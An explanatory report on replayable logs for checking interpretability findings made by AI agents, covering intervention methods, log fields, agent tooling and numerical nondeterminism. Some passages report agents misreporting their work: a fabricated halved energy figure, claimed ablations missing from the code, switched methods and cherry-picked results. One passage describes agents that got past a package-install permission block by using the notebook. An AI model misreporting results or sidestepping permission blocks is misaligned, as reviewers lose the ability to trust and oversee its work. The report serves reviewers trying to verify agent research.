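# Replayable experiment logs as evidence for interpretability findings made by AI agents

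## How AI agents run interpretability experiments, and why reviewers want a log

A replayable experiment log is an ordered record of the experiments an AI agent ran, detailed enough for someone else to rerun them. The experiments here are in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Until recently people did most of this work by hand, but language-model agents now do a good deal of it. They pick a part of a network, alter it, measure what changes and write up a mechanism. For example, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a group of agents that propose hypotheses about a model's internals, run the experiments, check the results and revise.

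The investigating agent plans the work and reports a finding about the target model, which is the network under study. Chenhao Tan (2025) argued in the late 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it had replaced running the experiments as the bottleneck.

### The target model and claims about it

The target model is usually a transformer, the design behind current language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared running total, called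 the residual stream. Because the outputs are summed, experimenters can change one of them and let the rest of the computation proceed.

MLP blocks consist of neurons, each of which produces a single number. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers increasingly work with features. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal values, often a direction, that corresponds to one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as something that must both predict the concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal values down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any token.

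A mechanism claim is a claim that a behaviour depends on particular components, each with a job. A well-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, where a circuit is a set of components that carry out a behaviour together. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

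The claim that a circuit explains a behaviour can be true to different degrees. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs on substituted values. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. A reviewer can therefore accept every number in a report and still dispute how much of the behaviour the circuit covers.

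### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Most evidence for a mechanism comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the target model's internal values during a run. Let M be a number that measures the behaviour, x an input and c a component.

Ablation removes the component's contribution. In the simplest version the experimenter sets its output to zero:

ablation effect = M(x) − M(x, with c ← 0)

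Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, and later layers may depend on the output's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for this reason, so they replaced outputs with their average over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names. Another option is to use the component's output on a single unrelated input.

The agents in *Mechanist* used zero ablation on Pythia-1B, a small open model. They told the model that a person held a false belief and then asked what that person believed. Zeroing head L4.H1 cut accuracy on these questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05 on ordinary text, which suggests the damage was specific.

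Activation patching replaces the component's output on one input with its output on another input, x′:

patching effect = M(x) − M(x, with c ← c(x′))

Some researchers run it in the opposite direction. They start from the altered prompt, insert the value from the original and measure how much of the behaviour returns. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant.

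Steering adds something instead of replacing it. The experimenter takes the model's internal state h at some layer and pushes it along a direction d with strength α:

h ← h + αd

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, steered Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT with features that agents had selected. With a good feature for Portuguese, the model answered an English request to introduce itself with "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma". With a poorly chosen feature, it answered in English. They scored each feature against an unsteered run and against a random direction of equal length, since a large enough push in any direction may change the output.

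### A patching example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent wants to know whether head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of the same kind, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than for the other name on average, and it is higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. The figures below are made up for illustration.

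The agent needs a second prompt with the same grammar but without the useful information: "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". It records the head's output at the final "to" in this prompt, then runs the original prompt with the recorded output in place of the head's own.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no change | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
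| Original prompt, head 9.9 patched | 14.9 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Second prompt, no change | 11.2 | 11.1 | 0.1 |

The patching effect is 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3. The two unpatched prompts differ by 3.4, so the patch removes about 38 per cent of the gap.

Suppose the agent instead uses the second prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The patched-in value now promotes the wrong name as well as withholding the right one, so the difference might fall to 0.9. The effect doubles to 2.6, although the head is the same. If this second prompt on its own scores −3.5, the total gap is 7.0 and the head accounts for 37 per cent of it, almost the same share as before. A reader can't interpret "an effect of 2.6" without knowing the second prompt and the total gap. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of metric, for instance logits or probabilities, can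 even reverse the ranking of components.

A small effect from removing a head can also be misleading, because other heads may take over part of its work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

### How an investigating agent works

An investigating agent works on the target model only through tool calls. Each call specifies arguments such as the prompts, the layer and the head, and software executes it and returns the result as text. The agent works in rounds, as does the circuit-analysis agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). It reads the latest results and writes down several hypotheses that would fit them. For head 9.9, these might be that the head copies whichever person is not acting, or that it copies the first name in the sentence. The agent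 then chooses calls that could distinguish between the hypotheses, here perhaps a prompt with the two names in reverse order. Once it judges one explanation good enough, it stops making calls and writes its report.

The agent usually decides how long this goes on. In the study by Tan and colleagues, ten agent configurations each searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represented a given concept, with 20 concepts in all and no cap on the number of steps. Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80.2 candidate features per investigation, and GPT-5.6 Sol tested 20.2. Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score (65.82, against 85.56 for features from human experts), tested 32.0. Every investigation ended with the agent submitting a single feature. Discarding candidates is a normal part of searching, but a reader who sees only the submitted feature cannot tell how many the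 agent tested.

### The report and the log

The report is the agent's written account of what it found. The experiment log is the ordered record of all the agent's calls and whatever someone needs to run them again. The report can differ from the log, sometimes seriously.

One of the concepts in Tan and colleagues' benchmark was the description of clinical symptoms. The agent GLM-5.2 tested its candidate feature on a patient history that contained no symptoms, and the feature still activated at 70.25. The agent dismissed this as negligible in its report and submitted the feature anyway. The feature probably detected the format of clinical documents. The experiment was complete, and the agent's only error was in interpreting the result.

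In other cases, the agent reports a result that no experiment produced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run, from outside interpretability, in which GPT-5-mini reported that pruning a network had cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file listed 1191.4 picojoules for both the pruned and unpruned networks. The agent had halved the number in its write-up, based on an assumption about how the hardware would behave. Chenhao Tan describes the same fault in interpretability work, where agents claim ablation studies that do not appear in their code.

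In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ask any research agent for a narrative, consisting of its plan and report, and for code and data that a reviewer can run, with a walkthrough. Comparing the plan with the code also helps reviewers notice when an agent has dropped its intended method for one that gives a more favourable result.

Reviewers often cannot make these comparisons because the records are not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83 per cent released code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution traces a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

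### Reading, replaying and rerunning

A reviewer's easiest check is to read the outputs recorded in the log. That is enough to catch the missing ablation, the 596 picojoules and the 70.25. The log may also show what information the agent had at each point. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores the full context before every model call, along with each tool call and file change, so a researcher doesn't have to infer from the final output what the agent had seen. But a reviewer who only reads the log has to trust that the recorded outputs came from the target model.

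A reviewer can test that by replaying the log, which means executing the logged calls again with the recorded arguments, without running the agent, and comparing the new outputs with the old. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a working version in which the agent's run records include a single entry point that regenerates every reported number, table and figure with no AI calls. A successful replay is good evidence that the measurements are real and that the code runs outside the agent's own session, but it doesn't show that the agent's conclusions follow from the measurements. Replaying GLM-5.2's test, for example, should reproduce the 70.25, but what the report says about that number would still be wrong.

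A reviewer can also rerun the investigation by giving the same agent, or another one, the original question and letting it choose new experiments. This could show whether the conclusion depends on the experiments the agent chose in the original run. However, some agents' results vary far more between runs than others'. Over three independent runs in Tan and colleagues' study, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.41 points for Claude Opus 5 and 7.40 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Disagreement between two Luna runs would therefore be weak evidence that the original log was unsound. Agreement is not conclusive either, because an agent prone to a particular mistake may repeat it.

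Terminology varies between authors. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, calls work "reproducible" when others can recover the results without AI, and "replayable" when the full transcript is public, so that others can reconstruct the process and see whether independent models reach the same results. "Replayable" in this sense is closer to rerunning the work than to replaying it. Barnes also proposes a six-level scale for how well researchers have controlled and recorded AI's role, and states that a high rating does not mean the results are true.

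Interpretability research by humans shows why that caution is needed. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Both sets of experiments would presumably have replayed successfully, even though the accounts conflicted.

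With a good replayable log, a reviewer should be able to check whether an agent really zeroed head L4.H1 and whether the accuracy that came back was 0.34. It is harder to check how the agent selected the results it reported. One of the worries Ding and colleagues list is that a result may have been picked after the fact from many attempts. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability papers by people already tend to show favourable examples and may leave out the failures. A log that holds all eighty candidate features at least lets a reviewer see the discarded ones, but replaying them, even perfectly, does not establish whether the agent chose fairly among them.

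## What a log must record for each intervention to be rerun

To replay an intervention, a reviewer needs the exact arguments of the call, the same weights and the same software. Several existing tools record some of this, but their developers mostly built them to share experiments or study agents, so each leaves out things an auditor would want.

### A log entry for one activation patch

The entry below covers the earlier example, in which an agent patches head 9.9 of GPT-2 small. The entry numbers, settings and measurements are fictional.

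| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entry and order | Entry 212, directly after entry 211 in the same session |
| Status | Completed without an error in 0.4 seconds |
| Weights | openai-community/gpt2, with the repository revision and a checksum of the weights file |
| Tokenizer | Same repository and revision; no start-of-text token added |
| Software | Exact versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers and nnsight |
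| Precision | 32-bit floating point |
| Hardware | One Nvidia A100 GPU, with driver version |
| Original prompt | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (14 tokens, with their ID numbers) |
| Second prompt | "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" (14 tokens, with their ID numbers) |
| Component | Layer 9, head 9, counting from zero: columns 576 to 639 of the input to the attention output projection |
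| Token position | 13 in both prompts, counting from zero (the final "to") |
| Change | Replace the head's value in the original run with its value from the second prompt |
| Metric | Source code for the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John" at position 13 |
| Seed | 0 |
| Returned value | 3.5 unpatched, 2.2 patched, 0.1 on the second prompt |

A model's name doesn't identify its exact weights, because the owner of an online repository can upload new files under the same name. The revision identifies one version of the repository. The checksum is a short string computed from the file's contents, and the reviewer can use it to confirm that the downloaded file is the right one. The configuration for Seer, a library for running interpretability agents on rented GPUs, includes the model's name but lists no setting for the revision. One of Seer's examples loads a small fine-tuned adapter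 on top of Gemma-2-9B-IT, so a log of that experiment would need one revision for the model and another for the adapter.

The precision of a model's weights can matter as much as the model's revision. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide*, which documents a toolkit that agents can operate by themselves, uses a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B in its example investigation. The copy's weights are rounded from the originals, so a result from one model may not hold in the other.

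The component field must be specific enough to locate the head in memory. GPT-2 small packs the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one row of 768 numbers, 64 per head. Head 9 occupies columns 576 to 639 if heads are numbered from zero, and columns 512 to 575 if they are numbered from one. The metric field can be ambiguous in a similar way, since GPT-2's tokenizer treats " Mary" with a leading space and "Mary" without one as different tokens.

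If an intervention call fails, its log entry should contain the error message in place of a returned value. A reviewer can then tell a crashed experiment from one that the agent ran successfully but left out of its report.

### How a missing field changes the result

The word "to" occurs twice in the original prompt, at positions 5 and 13. If the log records only that the agent patched the head "at 'to'", a reviewer might choose position 5. The model predicts the name at position 13, and the head's output at position 5 can influence that prediction only through later layers. The reviewer might find an effect close to zero where the agent found 1.3.

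Even a numbered position is ambiguous unless the log states how positions are counted. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) introduces a library for specifying interventions. Its first example edits "The capital of Spain is" at index 3, which a code comment labels the 3rd token. Python counts from zero, so index 3 is "Spain", while the third word is "of". A later example in the same paper labels index 3 the fourth token. Some libraries also add a start-of-text token to each prompt, which raises the index of every other token by one. Position 13 in the GPT-2 example would then be "drink".

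Without the metric code, a reader cannot tell what the returned value measures. In the GPT-2 example, the patch lowers the logit for "Mary" by 1.1 and the logit difference between the two names by 1.3, which is 38 per cent of the gap between the prompts. The probability of "Mary" when the model must choose between the two names falls from 97 to 90 per cent. An agent could accurately report the effect as 1.1, 1.3, 38 per cent or 7 percentage points.

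A sample log entry in the mlxterp guide records the hypothesis (the layer 5 MLP handles factual recall), the method (activation patching), two effects (0.82 for layer 5 and 0.15 for layer 10), the duration and the conclusion that layer 5 has an "82% recovery effect". It omits the metric, the prompts, the token position, the seed and the model version, which are needed to rerun the experiment. Elsewhere the guide uses a distance between vectors as the metric in one example and registers a logit difference in another, so a reader can't tell which quantity the 82 per cent refers to.

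Some metrics include a processing step that is easy to forget. The attention tool that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent drops the start-of-text token and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one. If a head puts 70 per cent of its attention on that token, 20 per cent on the previous word and 10 per cent elsewhere, rescaling raises the previous word's share to 67 per cent. A reviewer who reads the raw weights would probably interpret the head differently.

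Updating a library can change an experiment even if the agent's code stays the same. For example, NDIF's *nnsight* is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values. In version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returned a small container, and `output[0]` selected the internal values for every prompt in the batch. In version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, the layer returns the values directly, so `output[0]` selects only the first prompt. An old script that zeroes `output[0]` on 100 prompts would now alter only one of them, with no error message, and an average effect of 2.0 would shrink to about 0.02. A test on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions would give the same result. The change may have come from another library that nnsight depends on, which is a reason to record the versions of all libraries.

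Recording package versions once at the start may not be enough. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes agents that hit a permission block when they tried to install packages, then realised they could install them through the notebook. The log should record the versions again whenever the agent installs something.

The GPT-2 patch contains no random step, so its seed hardly matters. The seed does matter in one of Wu and colleagues' examples, which adds random numbers to the first four tokens of "The Space Needle is in downtown". The code sets no seed, so every run adds different noise. The log must also record the noise distribution, because that example draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, while a case study later in the paper uses Gaussian noise.

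The component field must list every layer the agent changed. In the same case study, Wu and colleagues reproduce a well-known experiment on where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They restore whole-layer outputs one layer at a time, but restore MLP or attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers at once, so the MLP result for layer 15 comes from restoring layers 10 to 19. A reviewer who restored the MLP output in layer 15 alone would run a much weaker intervention.

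A log must record the order of calls because calls in one session share variables. The code for the noise example names its settings `noising_config` but builds the model from `config`. This would cause an error in a fresh session, but if an earlier notebook cell had defined `config`, the code would run and apply that cell's intervention. A reviewer would have to rerun the preceding calls in their original order to reproduce that result.

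### Extra fields for ablation and steering

A log entry for an ablation must record the replacement value and exactly what the agent replaced, even when the value is zero. An agent could use "ablating layer 0" to describe two different interventions. The nnsight examples zero the output of an entire GPT-2 block, which erases the residual stream at that point, including everything that earlier layers wrote to it. Zeroing the same layer's MLP output removes only that MLP's contribution.

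If the replacement is an average, the entry should include the dataset and its version, the prompts used, and whether the agent averaged each token position separately or all of them together. An average over ordinary web text would remove information about the grammar as well as the names, so the measured effect could be quite different from that of an average over sentences with the same grammar. The log can also include the average, since it is small (64 numbers for one head). The reviewer can then repeat the ablation even if the dataset disappears, but would still need the data to check the average.

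Steering needs more fields, because the output is usually generated text. Wu and colleagues specify a steering experiment fairly fully for TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They multiply the model's embedding of the word "happy" by 0.3 and add it to the MLP output of every layer at every generation step. The prompt is "Once upon a time there was a", and the model always picks the most likely next token, so the seed makes no difference. With random sampling, the entry would also need the temperature, the seed, the maximum length and the number of samples. If an agent generates 50 stories and quotes the happiest, its log should include all 50.

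The log must specify the steering vector as precisely as its scale. Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene* steers the same model towards happiness in two ways. The first adds the word embedding at a scale of 0.3. The second runs the model on the prompt " Happy", collects the internal values at each layer and adds those at a scale of 0.1. Both methods could be described as "steered towards happy", but they produce different stories.

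The size of an intervention depends on the vector's length as well as the scale. In one Seer example, the agent subtracts the layer 15 activations for a neutral text from those for a biased text and adds the difference at a scale of 2.0. If the difference had length 40, the added vector would have length 80. If the agent had first normalized the difference to length 1, the added vector would have length 2. It is safest to store the vector exactly as the agent applied it, with the two texts used to compute it. The entry should also state whether the agent steered the prompt tokens, the generated tokens or both.

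Researchers often use another language model to judge the steered text. When they do, the log must record the judge's exact version, its instructions and its individual verdicts. Haklay and colleagues used a judge to compare their agent's explanations with human ones, but they identify it only as GPT-5, a name that a provider can keep while updating the model. The mlxterp guide uses the dated identifier claude-sonnet-4-20250514 in an example where a model labels features. A provider may still withdraw a dated version, and a reviewer would then have only the stored verdicts.

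### Saving an intervention as a file with nnsight or pyvene

Both nnsight and pyvene can store an intervention in a form that researchers can share. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) represents an experiment as an intervention graph, a list of operations with connections to the model's own computation. Some connections read values from the model, and others write values into it. For a patch, the graph would read the head's output during the run on the second prompt and write it into the run on the original prompt. Researchers can keep the graph under version control or send it to NDIF's servers, which run it on a preloaded model.

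In the paper's main example, the graph sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie". The graph covers the intervention and the output that the researcher asked to keep. The code that picks the most likely token and converts it to a word runs afterwards, outside the graph. An agent that also calculated its metric outside the graph would have to log the metric separately. The example also names the model but not its revision.

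Later versions of nnsight work differently. According to NDIF, version 0.6.2 captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which waits for the model to reach each value. A log could store that code, but it would also need the values of any variables the code uses from earlier in the session, such as the head number.

Wu and colleagues' pyvene describes an intervention as a set of named settings, which a researcher can save to a file and share online. In their first example, the settings specify layer 0, the MLP output and the replacement of one value by another. The prompt, the position, the replacement value of zero and the three dimensions to replace (10, 11 and 12) are arguments to a later call, so the saved settings don't include them. A reviewer who loaded those settings and ran them without specifying dimensions would overwrite all 768. Stanford NLP's tutorial warns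 that users still need the source data and suggests uploading it separately.

Neither library keeps a history of runs by default. In the tutorial, the researcher saves an intervention to a temporary folder and gets a message that the folder already exists. An agent that saved each attempt to the same folder would probably end up with only the last one.

### Whether failed and overwritten work survives

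Suppose an agent patches head 9.9 at position 5 in a notebook cell and gets an effect of 0.0. It then changes the position to 13, reruns the cell and gets 1.3. The log should include both runs, because the agent tried two positions and will probably report only one.

Goodfire's research agent, Scribe, records each experiment in its own Jupyter notebook, a document made of code cells with the output under each cell. The notebook has a timestamp and a descriptive label, and includes commentary alongside the code and results. But it holds only the current text of each cell and the output of its latest run, so if Scribe edited and reran a cell, its main record would lose the first run. Error messages disappear in the same way once the agent has fixed and rerun the cell. Goodfire regards rerunning a single cell as a major advantage, because the agent can fix an error without reloading the model,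 but does not describe any store of earlier versions. When Goodfire's agents worked with scripts instead, they left confusing folders full of near-duplicates with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, which did preserve the earlier attempts.

Jupyter numbers each execution, so a jump from 7 to 9 suggests a run is missing. The gap doesn't show what the run contained, and some tools let an agent remove the number. For example, Datalayer's *Jupyter MCP Server*, a separate tool for operating notebooks, has a command that clears a cell's output and execution count.

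The agent's transcript is a better place to look, because Scribe executes code through tool calls and a full transcript should therefore contain both versions of the cell and both results. Goodfire has used transcripts for a similar purpose. GPT-5 read Claude Sonnet 4's transcripts and found an error in Sonnet's experiment code.

Seer, which is built on Scribe according to the funding platform Manifund, has the same weakness. It continually saves the notebook to an output folder, and the agent can change earlier cells. The position-5 run would survive if the researcher happened to take a snapshot of the remote machine between the two runs. Seer also passes the agent's messages to the researcher's script as they arrive, but most of its example scripts discard them, though a few extra lines of code could write them to a file.

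In another mode, Seer's agent can use only functions that the researcher has chosen, which run on a remote GPU. Those functions would be a good place to write the log, because every experiment on the target model passes through them. Seer can also hide the model's name from the agent to avoid biasing the investigation, and the functions could still log the name when the agent can't.

mlxterp would preserve the first result but probably not the experiment behind it. Its results file is append-only, meaning that new entries go at the end and old ones stay. Both 0.0 and 1.3 should therefore appear, provided the agent logs both. However, the agent writes each new experiment into the same script, `experiment.py`, and its instructions are to commit informative findings, which have their own folder. If the agent judged the first run uninformative, the reviewer might find an entry with an effect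 of 0.0 and no code that explains it. The sample entry also has no field for an error, so it is unclear how a crashed experiment would appear.

Dreadnode's *AgentLens* (2026) handles the edited cell best. It runs Claude Code agents and keeps a version history of their working folder in a repository hidden from the agent. After each step in which the agent uses a tool, AgentLens records what changed in the files, so it keeps both versions of the notebook. It also stores tool results, which would include error messages, and the raw requests to the agent's model with their sampling settings. If one command overwrote a file several times, AgentLens could miss the earlier versions, because only the last would exist when the step ended.

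The record covers the agent much better than the target model. *Output Structure*, the tool's guide to its files, lists the configuration, transcripts, file changes and raw requests for each run. It lists no file for the target model's revision, the library versions or the GPU. Those details would be recorded only if the agent's code printed or saved them. The AgentLens replay command restores the files to a chosen step and lets the agent continue with new choices. In the terms used here, that is a rerun of the investigation from a midpoint. The command also can't undo changes outside the working folder, such as network requests.

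Hugging Face's *Logbooks* describes a simpler approach. The agent adds a short prefix to the command for each experiment, and the software records the command, scripts, output, duration and an exit code that shows whether the run failed. The logbook would omit any experiment the agent ran without the prefix. The researcher can attach the agent's transcript to the same logbook, and comparing the two should reveal any missing experiments.

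### Linking sentences in the report to log entries

If each entry has a permanent identifier, the report can cite it. The sentence "patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.3" would point to entry 212 and the returned values from which the agent calculated 1.3. A claim about an average would point to every entry in the average and the code that combined them. A broader claim, such as that the head copies names, would need several entries, including any that count against it.

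Existing formats contain most of the necessary identifiers. In the trace format in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. AgentLens uses the call's identifier to match the agent's transcript with its raw requests. Hugging Face's logbooks give each cell an identifier that readers can use to open the full cell. Datalayer's server refers to notebook cells by position, which is less reliable because a link to cell 7 would lead to different code if the agent inserted a cell above it.

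With such links, software could compare every number in a report with its log entry. That would catch a false number like the 596 picojoules, but not a misreading like GLM-5.2's, where the number was correct.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

A log could also store the target model's internal values for every run. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each of which outputs 768 numbers per token, so at four bytes a number, the block outputs for a 14-token prompt take up about 0.5 megabytes. The patch in the example involves three runs (original, second prompt and patched), which would add about 1.5 megabytes to its entry, compared with perhaps 2 kilobytes for the text fields. At that rate, the 6,382 tool calls that Haklay and colleagues' agent made would take up about 10 gigabytes. The model's 124 million parameters take up about 0.5 gigabytes, and the log needs only a reference to them.

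At every position, GPT-2 also produces a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. Storing all these logits would take more than five times as much space as storing the block outputs.

Recomputing the values from one run on 14 tokens takes a model of this size roughly 3.5 billion arithmetic operations, well under a second on a laptop. Recomputed values are also better evidence than stored ones, because the reviewer gets them directly from the model instead of relying on what someone saved.

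Storing activations and rerunning the model to recompute them are both harder with large models. The block outputs of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 4 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Few reviewers can run such a model themselves, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs a terabyte of GPU memory. A shared service like NDIF can run the saved intervention if it hosts the right model, but the reviewer then depends on the service's weights and software versions. Stored activations are most valuable when the reviewer has no access to the weights.

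A sensible compromise is to store only the values that the intervention used and recompute the rest. For the patch on head 9.9, these are the 64 numbers copied from the second prompt, which take up 256 bytes. If a rerun gives a different effect, the reviewer can compare the stored numbers with the recomputed ones, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. If they don't match, the problem is in the run on the second prompt. If they do, the reviewer can check the patched run or the metric. The agent's code has to save these values during the original run, because nnsight discards any that the script hasn't marked to keep.

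## Whether a rerun returns the same numbers

A reviewer who replays a logged call on the same GPU, with the same software and the same prompts in each batch, will usually get exactly the value in the log. If the GPU or the batch differs, the last few digits may change. For a patch on a fixed prompt, the change is usually too small to matter. In generated text, it can switch a token, and everything after it may then differ.

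### Why the same call can return a different value

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common for language models. The smallest bfloat16 number above 1.0 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1.0 and 0.0016, the sum rounds to 1.0, and after adding 0.0027 it rounds to 1.0 again. In 32-bit precision, both orders gave the same total.

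A language model computes each internal value by adding up hundreds or thousands of products. The GPU programs that do this adding, called kernels, may save time by splitting a long sum into parts, totaling them in parallel and combining the subtotals. The fastest split depends on the batch size, the number of prompts the model processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time, but that one row of a matrix gave a different result when the GPU multiplied it alone instead of with 2,047 others.

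A shared server batches each user's requests with other people's, so users can't control the batch size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed.

The numbers can also change with the GPU model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit precision on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using identical inputs. None of the seven returned the same bits on all three GPUs, although the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Standard libraries choose kernels separately for each type of GPU. The GPUs' specialised multiplication units also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

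A rerun can also return different numbers if the model processes the same text in a different way. While generating, a model normally caches some intermediate values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) attributes differences in 16-bit results to this cache alone, with no random sampling involved. A reviewer who runs a finished story through the model in one pass may therefore get slightly different activations from those that occurred during generation.

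### Why a fixed seed does not cure this

A seed sets the starting point of the random number generator that a program uses to sample tokens or add noise. It doesn't affect how a GPU groups its additions, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws the same distinction. A seed therefore can't guarantee that a rerun gives the same result for the patch on head 9.9 or for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

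PyTorch, the library that most of this research runs on, has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) used this setting with a fixed seed, and activations still changed with the batch size. The setting removes variation between identical runs, but changing the batch size changes the calculation.

Fixing the random seed may not make a rerun return the same numbers. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, shuffled labels at random to set a significance threshold. They fixed the seed, but Python went through the questions in a different order each time the program started, so the same random numbers were applied to different questions. The threshold varied by up to 0.02 between runs until they sorted the questions first.

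Some apparent hardware differences come from the prompts rather than the arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts, which increased the apparent disagreement between them by as much as 37.6 percentage points. A reviewer could spot this by comparing the token IDs in the log.

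### A single pass over a fixed prompt

Most patching and ablation experiments need only one pass of the model over each prompt. Khatri measured how much activations in a single pass change with batch size, running Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, the activations at the last prompt token typically changed by about 1 per cent in the two larger models and 0.5 per cent in Gemma. In 32-bit precision, at least 99.9 per cent of the larger models' activation vectors stayed identical to the last bit. The differences barely grew from layer to layer.

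Khatri then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. Changing the batch size or precision altered only 0.076 per cent of their classifications at the prompt. The model's top-ranked next token changed more often, for 2.1 per cent of inputs when the batch size changed in bfloat16, because the two leading tokens are often nearly tied. The top-ranked token is therefore a less repeatable metric for an agent to record than the logit difference.

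Khatri didn't patch or ablate anything, and the effect of a patch may be less stable than a probe's result because it is a difference between two measurements. If the effect is small, rounding error can be larger than the effect itself. Bfloat16 logits between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. The effect of 1.3 in the GPT-2 example is about 21 such steps, so it should still be detectable, but an effect of 0.05 would be smaller than one step.

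### Generated text after one changed token

In a steering experiment, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

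Once two runs differ in one token, their texts rarely match for long afterward. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then on a busy server. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's answers diverged on more than 90 per cent of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit precision. Its accuracy on a 30-problem competition set had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, even with greedy decoding.

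Such variation can matter for an ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that answer a trivia question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. Removing one direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations lowered the rate of these switches from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. In a separate check, they found that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit precision changed roughly one outcome label in ten, so they ran the whole study in 32-bit. Some of those changes would cancel out in an average, but a reviewer who replayed the ablation in 16-bit could easily miss the 4.8-point drop.

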